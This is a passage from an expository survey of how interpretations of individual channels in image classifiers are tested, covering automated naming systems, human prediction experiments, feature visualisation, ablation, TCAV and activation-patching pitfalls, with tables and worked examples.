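Another way to score these systems is to have an image generator draw the proposed property. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares the network's responses to these pictures with its responses to ordinary control photographs. The paper checks this method on output units whose categories are known. In a ResNet-18, correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random names 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

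Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this approach favours names that are too narrow. If the description is "Labrador", the generator draws Labradors, and a channel that responds to all dogs will respond strongly to them. The control photographs include too few other dogs to lower the AUC much. The test can therefore distinguish a correct name from a random one, but not "dog" from "Labrador".

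The newest comparison shows how much the choice of score matters. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, describe a system in which a language model proposes a name, an image generator draws it, and the network's response becomes feedback for the next proposal. After ten rounds and a final attempt to summarise the best names, LINE returns the name with the highest average response. They compared it with three other systems on 100 channels from each of several networks, including two versions of ResNet-50:

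| System | AUC, trained on ImageNet | Correlation, trained on ImageNet | AUC, trained on scenes | Correlation, trained on scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.84 | 0.057 |

The AUC is measured on generated pictures, and the correlation is measured on real photographs with SigLIP's scores as labels. LINE has a better AUC in both networks, but Describe-and-Dissect has the higher correlation in the network trained on scenes. An AUC of 0.97 can occur alongside a correlation of 0.08 if pictures of the named property reliably produce strong responses but few real photographs contain it. Most of the variation in the channel's response to those photographs would then come from something else.

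These correlations are also much lower than those from the crowdsourced study. In an automated comparison before that study, Oikarinen and colleagues also used SigLIP and measured a correlation of 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.033 here. The two groups probably turned SigLIP's output into labels differently, so the correlations are comparable only within each study.

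LINE and the AUC test used the same image generator, which could have inflated LINE's results. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above the other systems', and its correlation was about the same.

LINE records every name it tries, and the rejected names may be as useful as the winner for planning a held-out test. For channel 1255 of one network, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", the winner was "weightlifting", and the final summary was "table-based exercise". Photographs of an empty pool hall, a rack of dumbbells with nobody near it, and someone lifting a barbell outdoors would distinguish between these descriptions much better than more of the images that activate the channel most strongly.

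## Whether people can predict a channel's response

A channel may respond to a pattern that people can recognise but have no word for, such as the way pale fur meets a dark nose. Such a channel would score poorly when names are tested against labelled images. In another test, which requires no names, researchers show people example images for a channel, then check whether they can predict its response to new ones.

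### The two-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the version that most later studies use. The comparison of channels with learned directions described earlier relied on a similar test. For one channel, the original works like this:

1. Average the feature map to get one number per image, and rank a collection of photographs by that number.
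2. Put nine images with very high responses on one side of the screen and nine with very low responses on the other. These are the reference images.
3. Put two other photographs in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
4. Ask the participant which of the two also gets a strong response, and how confident they are.
5. Repeat with other photographs. The score is the share of correct answers.

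Guessing gives 50% on average, but scores based on few answers are noisy. Someone who guesses on 30 pairs will get 20 or more right about 5% of the time.

A score well above 50% means that the images at the two ends of the range differ in some way people can see, but it doesn't identify the difference. If the two new photographs show a spaniel and a lorry, people who think the channel responds to dogs, animals, fur or brown things will all correctly choose the spaniel. A high score also doesn't show that the channel is special, because random directions have coherent top images too, and people might predict responses along those directions just as well.

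### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know whether synthetic images explain a channel better than photographs do. Feature visualisation, the usual way to make them, starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the channel's response:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\eta\,\frac{\partial \bar a_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\bar a_k(x)$ is the mean of channel $k$'s feature map and $\eta$ is the size of each step. On its own, this method produces noisy images, so researchers add rules that favour more natural-looking ones.

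Synthetic images are supposed to isolate what causes a channel's response better than photographs do. For example, a synthetic image might contain only eyes. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, so a gallery of photographs can't easily show which of the two the channel responds to.

The experiments used channels from GoogLeNet, with ten participants in the first and 23 in the second:

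| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One high only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Without reference images, people's accuracy was close to chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers almost four seconds sooner. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't.

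The two new images are also photographs, which arguably gives photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that the goal is to explain how a channel responds to natural images. This seems right for a property like "a dog is present", which is a claim about photographs.

### Covering part of the picture

Someone who knows what drives a channel's response should also be able to predict how the response changes when part of the image is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), again with GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that the channel responded to very strongly and placed a plain square, 90 pixels wide, at every possible position on it. They kept two copies, one with the square where it lowered the response most and one with the square where it lowered the response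 least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher response. For a channel that responds to dogs' faces, that should be the copy with the face still visible.

Fifty online participants saw each kind of reference image, and two of the researchers also took the test:

| Reference images | Online participants | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
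| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The synthetic images had no advantage here either, although they are supposed to be good at isolating causes. People scored 60% without knowing anything about the channel, probably because channels tend to respond to whatever is prominent in a picture. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would score 63%, only about four points less than people scored with the reference images.

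These scores are much lower than the 92% in the first test because both copies come from the same photograph, so recognising the right kind of photograph no longer helps. A person could correctly predict that a channel responds more strongly to dog photographs than to lorry photographs without knowing whether it responds to the muzzle, the ears or the lawn.

People's accuracy varied widely between channels. It was near chance or slightly above for most, but a few channels were easy to predict, including one that seems to respond to yellow next to black. Some pairs were also hard because the two squares had similar effects on the response, and accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more.

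### How a network processes synthetic images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason why synthetic images help so little. They made a synthetic image for every GoogLeNet output unit, each of which represents one category by design. They then compared the network's internal responses to each synthetic image with its responses to photographs of the same category, such as crocodiles.

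On the similarity scale, 1 is the typical value for two photographs from the same category and 0 is the typical value for two from different categories. In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same category was close to 0. For example, the synthetic crocodile was no more similar to real crocodiles than photographs of pizza or flowers were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes the synthetic images differently from photographs through most of its layers, even though both produce high outputs. This is only indirect evidence about channels in the middle of the network, since the images were made to activate output units.

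In a ResNet-50, 156 channels (0.69%) had a response of zero to every image in ImageNet's training set, yet their synthetic images looked as ordinary as those of other channels. If one of these synthetic images appeared to show a dog's face, it would be a mistake to conclude that the channel detects dogs in photographs. GoogLeNet had no such channels. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it to make its synthetic images misleading, with little or no loss of accuracy.

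Even perfect knowledge of the images with the highest and lowest responses leaves the rest of the range open. Suppose $x$ measures how clearly a picture shows a dog, from 0 to 1, and two channels respond as follows:

$$A(x)=x,\qquad B(x)=\max(0,\;100x-99)$$

Channels A and B both give 0 when there is no dog and 1 for the clearest possible dog. But for a fairly clear dog with $x=0.9$, channel A gives 0.9 and channel B gives 0. Someone who has seen only the responses to the two extreme images can't tell which channel produced them.

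Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, the extreme images alone aren't enough to guarantee an accurate prediction. Always predicting a response halfway between the lowest and the highest is wrong by at most half the range, and no method that uses only the extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. Such a method can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's response is nearer the top or the bottom, which is similar to the two-choice test. Guarantees of that kind need strong assumptions, such as a known limit on how quickly the response can change between similar images.

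The theorems are consistent with the 82% that people scored with synthetic images, because they cover the worst case, and a trained channel may be much more predictable than the worst function a network could compute. But they show that predicting extreme responses well doesn't guarantee predicting those in the middle of the range, so we have to measure that separately.

### Larger networks and harder pairs

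Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the two-choice test on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). More than 1,900 people judged 767 channels and other units from nine networks, with about 30 people per unit. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million learned weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

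With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on average. None of the eight newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, although some classify images far more accurately. So making a network larger or better at its task doesn't seem to make its channels easier to understand.

The 80% comes from pairs taken from the extremes of the range. The hypothetical dog channel from the previous section, tested on 10,000 images, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a participant believes that the channel responds to dogs, so they choose the image with a dog and guess if both images or neither has one. If a share $p_h$ of the high images and $p_l$ of the low images show dogs, the participant's expected score is

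$$\frac12+\frac{p_h-p_l}{2}$$

Take the low image from the bottom 5,000, where 1% of images have dogs, and vary only the high image:

| Rank of the high image | Share with dogs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 99% | 99% |
| 101–900 | 78% | 88.5% |
| 901–2,000 | 30% | 64.5% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 3% | 51% |

The channel and the participant's understanding of it are the same in every row. A researcher who used only the first row would report that the participant understood the channel almost perfectly, even though the channel misses two in five dogs at the threshold used earlier.

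Zimmermann and colleagues tried harder pairs on two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on captioned images. They kept the reference images but took the new images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the channel's responses instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic references, it fell almost to chance on harder pairs. The channels that people predicted best on easy pairs weren't reliably the best on harder ones, so the easy test is also a poor way to choose channels for closer study.

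How strongly a drop in people's accuracy counts against a proposed property depends on how common the property is. With 120 dog breeds, as assumed earlier, about 12% of ImageNet's photographs show dogs. For an accurate dog channel, the photographs at the 99th and 95th percentiles would still show dogs, so people should find those pairs easy. The photographs at the 85th percentile would not show dogs. A large drop at the 99th percentile is therefore strong evidence against "this channel detects dogs".

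But only 0.2% of the photographs show airplanes. Even a perfect airplane channel would have no airplanes at the 99th percentile, so people could fail there despite understanding the channel. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the strongest responses might form a separate group with its own meaning, and found that responses tapered off smoothly, with no second peak. This suggests that the harder test is fair for common properties, but a group as small as 0.2% of the images might not show up as a peak.

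### Replacing people with a similarity score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of references $E$, with + for high responses and − for low ones. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

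$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in a linear probe. The result is close to 1 if each new image resembles its own side's references more than the other side's. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs. (The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.16. Since these similarities can't exceed 1, multiplying by 0.16 would cap $p$ at about 0.65, far below the reported scores, so the code presumably divides by it.)

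Across the units from the 2023 study, this score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. The highest correlation it could reach was roughly 0.82, because having only 30 answers per unit made the accuracy measurements noisy. The similarity index of Klindt and colleagues matched people well only in early layers.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that people had not yet judged. From GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 such units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. In a new experiment with 236 people, accuracy was highest for the high-scoring units, lowest for the low-scoring units, and in between for randomly chosen units. This is good evidence that the score predicts people's accuracy on easy pairs.

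Researchers used the score to compare over 70 million units from 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (correlation of −0.54). In convolutional layers, scores rose with depth through most of the network, then fell near the end.

A high score is weak evidence that a channel represents something like "a dog is present". Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple patterns, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, a channel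 that responds to blue could easily score higher than one that reliably detects dogs.

### Right answers by elimination

Borowski and colleagues noted in 2020 that they were often surprised when participants picked the correct image. A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) suggests one explanation. The researchers reran the two-choice test on two of the networks from the 2023 study, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range (ranked 25,000th out of 50,000). These images carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored close to 50%.

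| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformative high references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26.4 points |

Both control scores were significantly above chance. The low references were still on the screen, so people could reject the new image that resembled them. For example, if the low references all show maize, the correct answer is probably the picture without maize, whatever the unit responds to.

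Colin and colleagues point out that subtracting the control scores reverses the ranking of the two networks, putting ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, ahead of the convolutional ResNet-50. But subtraction favours the network with the lower control score, because a lower score leaves more room for improvement. Dividing each difference by the largest possible one gives 23/40 = 57.5% for the ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% for the ViT, which are nearly equal. The control experiment shows that a raw score of 80% overstates what people have learned about the unit, but it doesn't establish which network is easier to understand.

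### Pointing and describing

To avoid elimination, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They tested directions found by sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, so the results don't carry over directly to convolutional channels, though the tasks would work for them too. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs with strong responses, each with a heatmap marking where the direction responded. They then did one of two things:

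- **Pointing.** They clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a response. A click on a spot with an average response scores 50 and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. The networks' median scores ranged from 71 to 86.
- **Describing.** They wrote a short description of what the direction responds to. CLIP compared it with the relevant parts of the nine photographs, and a language model measured how well different people's descriptions agreed.

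The 377 participants who passed the quality checks were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 had the lowest scores for both pointing and agreement. People's sense that a gallery makes sense is evidently not a reliable sign that they have understood it.

The pointing test can distinguish some properties that the two-choice test can't. If a channel responds to muzzles, a participant who thinks it responds to whole dogs may click on the back or the tail and get a low score. The description test is less demanding because CLIP compares each description with the same top images the participant has just seen. The description "dog" could therefore score well even if the channel doesn't respond to most dogs.

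Neither task tests whether people can predict when a direction will not respond. In the pointing task, Colin and colleagues used only photographs in which the direction was among the three most important for the network's prediction, so there was always a response to locate. Adding photographs with weak responses, such as ones of dogs seen from behind, and letting people answer "nowhere" would test this.

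## Changing the image or the channel

Most of the tests so far use unedited photographs, so they can't distinguish a channel's response to a dog from its response to the lawn under it if the two nearly always appear together. Changing the image while keeping the network fixed tests what the channel responds to. Most of the earlier tests also don't show what later layers do with the channel's response, which is the subject of claim (d) from the first section. To test that, researchers change the channel's response and keep the image the same.

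### Dog or lawn

Suppose a researcher edits each of several hundred scenes into four versions, with and without a dog and with and without grass. In the original collection, 80% of the dog photographs and 10% of the others show grass. Three channels have these average responses:

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Dog, no grass | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass, no dog | 3 | 9 | 1 |
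| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog photographs minus others, unedited | 7.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Effect of adding a dog, on grass | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Effect of adding a dog, no grass | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the unedited photographs, all three channels appear to respond to dogs. The edits show that only channel A responds to dogs in general, and that grass accounts for 1.4 of its response of 7.4. Channel B responds only to grass. Channel C responds only when a dog and grass are both present, so averaging the dog's effect with and without grass to get 4 would misrepresent both cases.

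Another useful edit is to move the dog from the left of the picture to the right. The peak in the feature map should move with it. If the peak stays where it was, something in the background is causing it.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of LINE's names by removing the named object with an image generator. In a ResNet50 trained on scenes, channel 1564's response fell to nearly zero without the volcano, and channel 549's did the same without the steam train. This is good evidence that something about those objects drives the channels. But removing a volcano also removes a cone shape and often some smoke, so channel 1564 could be responding to any of these.

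The generator sometimes failed to remove the object or added visible flaws, which made it unclear whether the channel's name was wrong or the edit was bad. The same uncertainty applies to the patch swaps in the Polysemanticity Index study. A control edit, such as removing a bench the same size as the dog, helps to separate the two explanations. If removing the bench lowers the response as much as removing the dog, the editing itself is probably responsible.

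Researchers can test whether a response depends on something being absent by adding it to the image. Hesse and colleagues suspected that a medical classifier treated the lack of a colourful patch as evidence for "malignant". When they pasted such a patch into a malignant image, the negative contributions to "malignant" became much stronger, as they had predicted.

### One channel among 365 categories

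The usual way to change a channel is ablation, normally by setting its whole feature map to zero.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective channels are also the most important. They scored each channel's class selectivity for the category that produced its highest mean response. They removed the channels one at a time and recorded the change in test loss, a measure of error over all the test images.

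In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, channels' selectivity and importance had a correlation of −0.43, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective channels may be misleading. They also noted that they had tested selectivity for categories, not for features, so the result may not carry over to a channel for fur or wheels.

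Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a channel affects accuracy on each category separately. One conv5 channel in a scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels (46 of the 200 test photographs in that category) and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points.

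The two studies are compatible because overall accuracy is an average. If all 365 categories have the same number of test images,

$$\text{overall drop}=\frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}\text{drop}_c$$

A 50-point drop in accuracy on waterfalls lowers overall accuracy across the 365 categories by only 50/365 = 0.14 points, and small gains in other categories can offset this. Morcos and colleagues measured the average change across all categories, and Zhou and colleagues also measured the largest drop in any single category. In the scene-trained AlexNet, the more selective a channel was, the less its removal lowered overall accuracy and the more it lowered accuracy on the worst-hit category.

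Picking the worst-hit of 365 categories will exaggerate the damage from removing a channel, but Zhou and colleagues largely controlled for this by also removing random directions. They applied a random rotation to the layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, the worst-hit category lost less accuracy than it did when they removed a channel.

A channel's overlap with labelled concepts also helped predict which category its removal would harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction. On channels from networks left out of the training, it picked the right category out of 365 for 39% of channels. This links Network Dissection's labels to what the network does, though the classifier was wrong for most channels.

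### Removing the ski-resort channels

Bau and colleagues removed groups of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16. They ranked the channels by how much each mattered for a category on the training images, then measured how much removing them hurt performance on held-out images. The four most important channels for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

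| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 categories (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column is balanced accuracy. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it finds about 63% of the ski resorts, and 53.5% means it finds about 7%. Results were similar for other categories. Removing the 20 most important channels for each category lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

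Removing the 20 channels must have made the network worse at recognizing other categories besides ski resorts, which makes sense if those categories also contain snow or mountains. An average fall of 0.7 points across 365 categories adds up to about 256 points, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them. Bau and colleagues found that the channels that mattered to the most categories also best matched a labelled concept.

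Ablation shows that a channel matters, but the channel may matter because it responds to something other than what its label names. A channel labeled "snow" may also respond to white walls. For a stricter test, researchers can combine ablation with image editing. They remove the channel while the network classifies photographs with snow, then repeat the test after editing the snow out. If the channel contributes by responding to snow, removing it should lower the ski-resort score for the original photographs but barely change it for the edited ones.

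When a dog channel is removed from an ImageNet network, the type of error that results also matters. A channel that responds equally to every breed can't help tell spaniels from setters, so removing it should make the network mistake dogs for things that aren't dogs. If removing it mostly makes the network confuse breeds, the channel probably carries information about breeds, and "a dog is present" is too broad a description.

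*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) presents a more recent way to choose which channels to remove, grouping them by their joint contributions to the output. In an ImageNet classifier, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on "black widow" and left other categories largely unaffected. Fewer channels also had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing a category when they were chosen by their contributions rather than their responses. A channel's contribution is therefore a better guide than its response to whether the network uses it to recognize a category.

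*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) started with the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. It reconstructed an image from each channel and ranked the channels by the share of the reconstruction's energy that fell on the tail. Removing the high-ranked channels first affected the network's predictions more than removing channels in random order, and the ranking also worked for other photographs in the category. This links the channels to a region of the picture, but it doesn't show whether they respond to tails or to something else there, such as dark fur.

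*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) gives a clear example, outside convolutional networks, of neurons that respond selectively to a property without influencing the model's output. The study restored 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, in a model that reconstructs images, but the reconstructions did not improve.

### Training networks to be less selective

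Ablation removes a channel from a network that learned with the channel in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective channels at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the channels. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, they found:

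| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No clear difference from ordinary training |
| 5 | Higher than ordinary | About 25% |

Reducing channel selectivity by a factor of about 20 in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. So networks can classify images well without highly selective channels. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results, because a network that has learned a bed channel may still depend on it.

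A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. In all but the final two convolutional layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into them. In the final two, the highest selectivity they could find barely changed. We would most expect to find "a dog is present" in those two layers, so the property may well survive there as a linear combination of channels after training has removed it from single channels.

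Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that many claims about channels are too vague to fail a test. They improve one hypothesis in four steps, which the table adapts to dogs:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Problem or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Dog channels are the foundation of how the network recognises dogs | No result could contradict "foundation" |
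| Weak | If dog channels matter, we should find some | They could exist without mattering |
| Average | If they are needed, removing them will lower test accuracy | Names an experiment and a result |
| Strong | The loss will be in dog photographs and larger for more selective channels; if combinations matter more, removing a dog direction will do more damage than removing single channels | Predicts where the damage falls and includes a rival |

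Morcos and colleagues' 2018 experiment tested something close to the third row, and Zhou and colleagues' experiment tested something closer to the fourth, which is partly why their results differ.

### TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how a small change along a chosen direction would affect the network's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, explain it with stripes and zebras:

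1. Collect pictures with stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets. The concept vector $v$ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and points towards the stripes.
3. For each zebra photograph $x$, compute the directional derivative, which is how fast the zebra score $h$ would rise if the layer's responses $f(x)$ moved along $v$:

$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

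4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is above zero.

Suppose a layer has two channels and $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$. If the gradients for four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), the derivatives along $v$ are 2.2, 0.2, 0.4 and −1.0. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. Only the signs affect the score, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1.

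Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test finds that its average score differs from 0.5, the value that *α-TCAV* (2026) describes as neutral. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) also says that the test is meant to rule out random variation.

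Repeated runs are essential near the output. If only a linear step separates the layer from the zebra score, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so nearly every direction scores exactly 0 or 1. A single run with a random concept could therefore easily score 1. But 500 runs can make a trivial effect statistically significant, as can a large sample of photographs.

Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. To check TCAV where they roughly knew the answer, they also trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were wrong, then tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks had relied on the picture for that class. Accuracy on cucumbers depended on how often the captions had been wrong. The TCAV scores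 followed the same pattern, which is stronger evidence than the zebra result because that result mainly agrees with what people expected.

The concept vector itself can be wrong, because a direction that is good for detecting a property may differ from the direction in which the property changes the responses. Suppose channel 1 responds to dogs plus brightness, and channel 2 to brightness alone. The best way to detect "dog" is channel 1 minus channel 2, or (1, −1), but adding a dog changes only channel 1. If a category's gradient is (1, 2), a dog raises its score by 1. The derivative along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1, so the TCAV result would wrongly imply that dogs lower the category's score.

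*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports errors of this kind in a controlled test with FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds. In a VGG16, the usual probe-based vector for "wing" gave a negative overall sensitivity when the true one was positive. Vectors based on how the responses change with the concept gave the right sign. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept vectors can mix related concepts, differ between layers and depend on where the concept appears. Position can matter in conv5 because TCAV gives each of the layer's 43,264 numbers a separate weight. If every example dog is in the middle of the picture, the vector may not work for a dog in the corner.

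### When interventions mislead

Removing a channel that the network uses may have no effect if another channel carries the same information. Suppose two channels each give 5 for a dog, and a later layer detects a dog whenever their sum is above 4. Removing either channel leaves a sum of 5, so the network still detects the dog, but removing both makes it miss every dog. AlexNet trained on ImageNet had 15 channels that matched dogs, so an experimenter should remove all 15 together and compare the damage with that from removing 15 random channels. Training can increase this redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with half of the conv5 channels randomly switched off at each step, removing any one channel afterwards did far less damage to the category it affected most than it did without this training.

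Ablation can also exaggerate a channel's importance by giving it a value it rarely or never takes. Morcos and colleagues compared setting feature maps to zero with setting them to their average over the training images, and using the average did more damage. A channel that usually outputs 0 and occasionally outputs 50, for example, might have an average of 1, so setting it to 1 everywhere would be much less normal than setting it to 0.

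Setting a channel to zero could give it an abnormal value if the channel is always active. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) notes the objection that zeroing whole neurons is too aggressive, and zeroes a neuron only when its response falls in the range linked to a concept. For example, if a channel gives 8 to 10 for dogs and 3 to 5 for poles, this could remove its response to dogs and keep its response to poles. It would not work if the two ranges overlapped.

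A more subtle problem arises when researchers change a direction instead of a channel. In activation patching, they run the network on image B but copy in part of its response to image A. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the new response is

$$a_B^{\text{new}}=a_B+(v\cdot a_A-v\cdot a_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that changing a feature map along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose channel 1 is 5 for photographs of dogs, but later layers give it no weight. Channel 2 is 0 for every photograph, but would raise the "dog" score if it were active. The paper calls a direction like channel 1 causally disconnected and one like channel 2 dormant.

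Suppose we now patch the component along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from a dog photograph, with activations (5, 0), into a photograph without a dog, with activations (0, 0). The result is (2.5, 2.5). Channel 2 is now active, and the network's output changes to "dog". The network appears to use $v$ to recognise dogs, although patching either channel alone would not change the output.

The same thing can happen when someone ablates a single channel. If two channels both give 5 for dogs and a later layer subtracts one from the other, they cancel and the dog has no effect on the output. Removing one channel leaves the other uncancelled, so the output changes for every dog photograph.

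Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 Small, a language model, when it had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. They fitted a direction to the responses of a component in the middle of the model, so that patching along it would switch the predicted name. This switched 4.2% of predictions, although patching the whole component switched none. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later steps, patching switched only 0.2%. A direction fitted to the running total that carries information through the model switched 74.8% of predictions, and 63.1% after the same correction, so most of that effect was real.

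These experiments don't show how common the illusion is in image networks, but the same algebra applies to them. The illusion is most likely to affect directions fitted to produce a chosen output. For a fitted "dog" direction, one warning sign would be that patching the direction has a larger effect than patching the whole layer. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't influence later layers and repeating the test would show how much of the effect remains.
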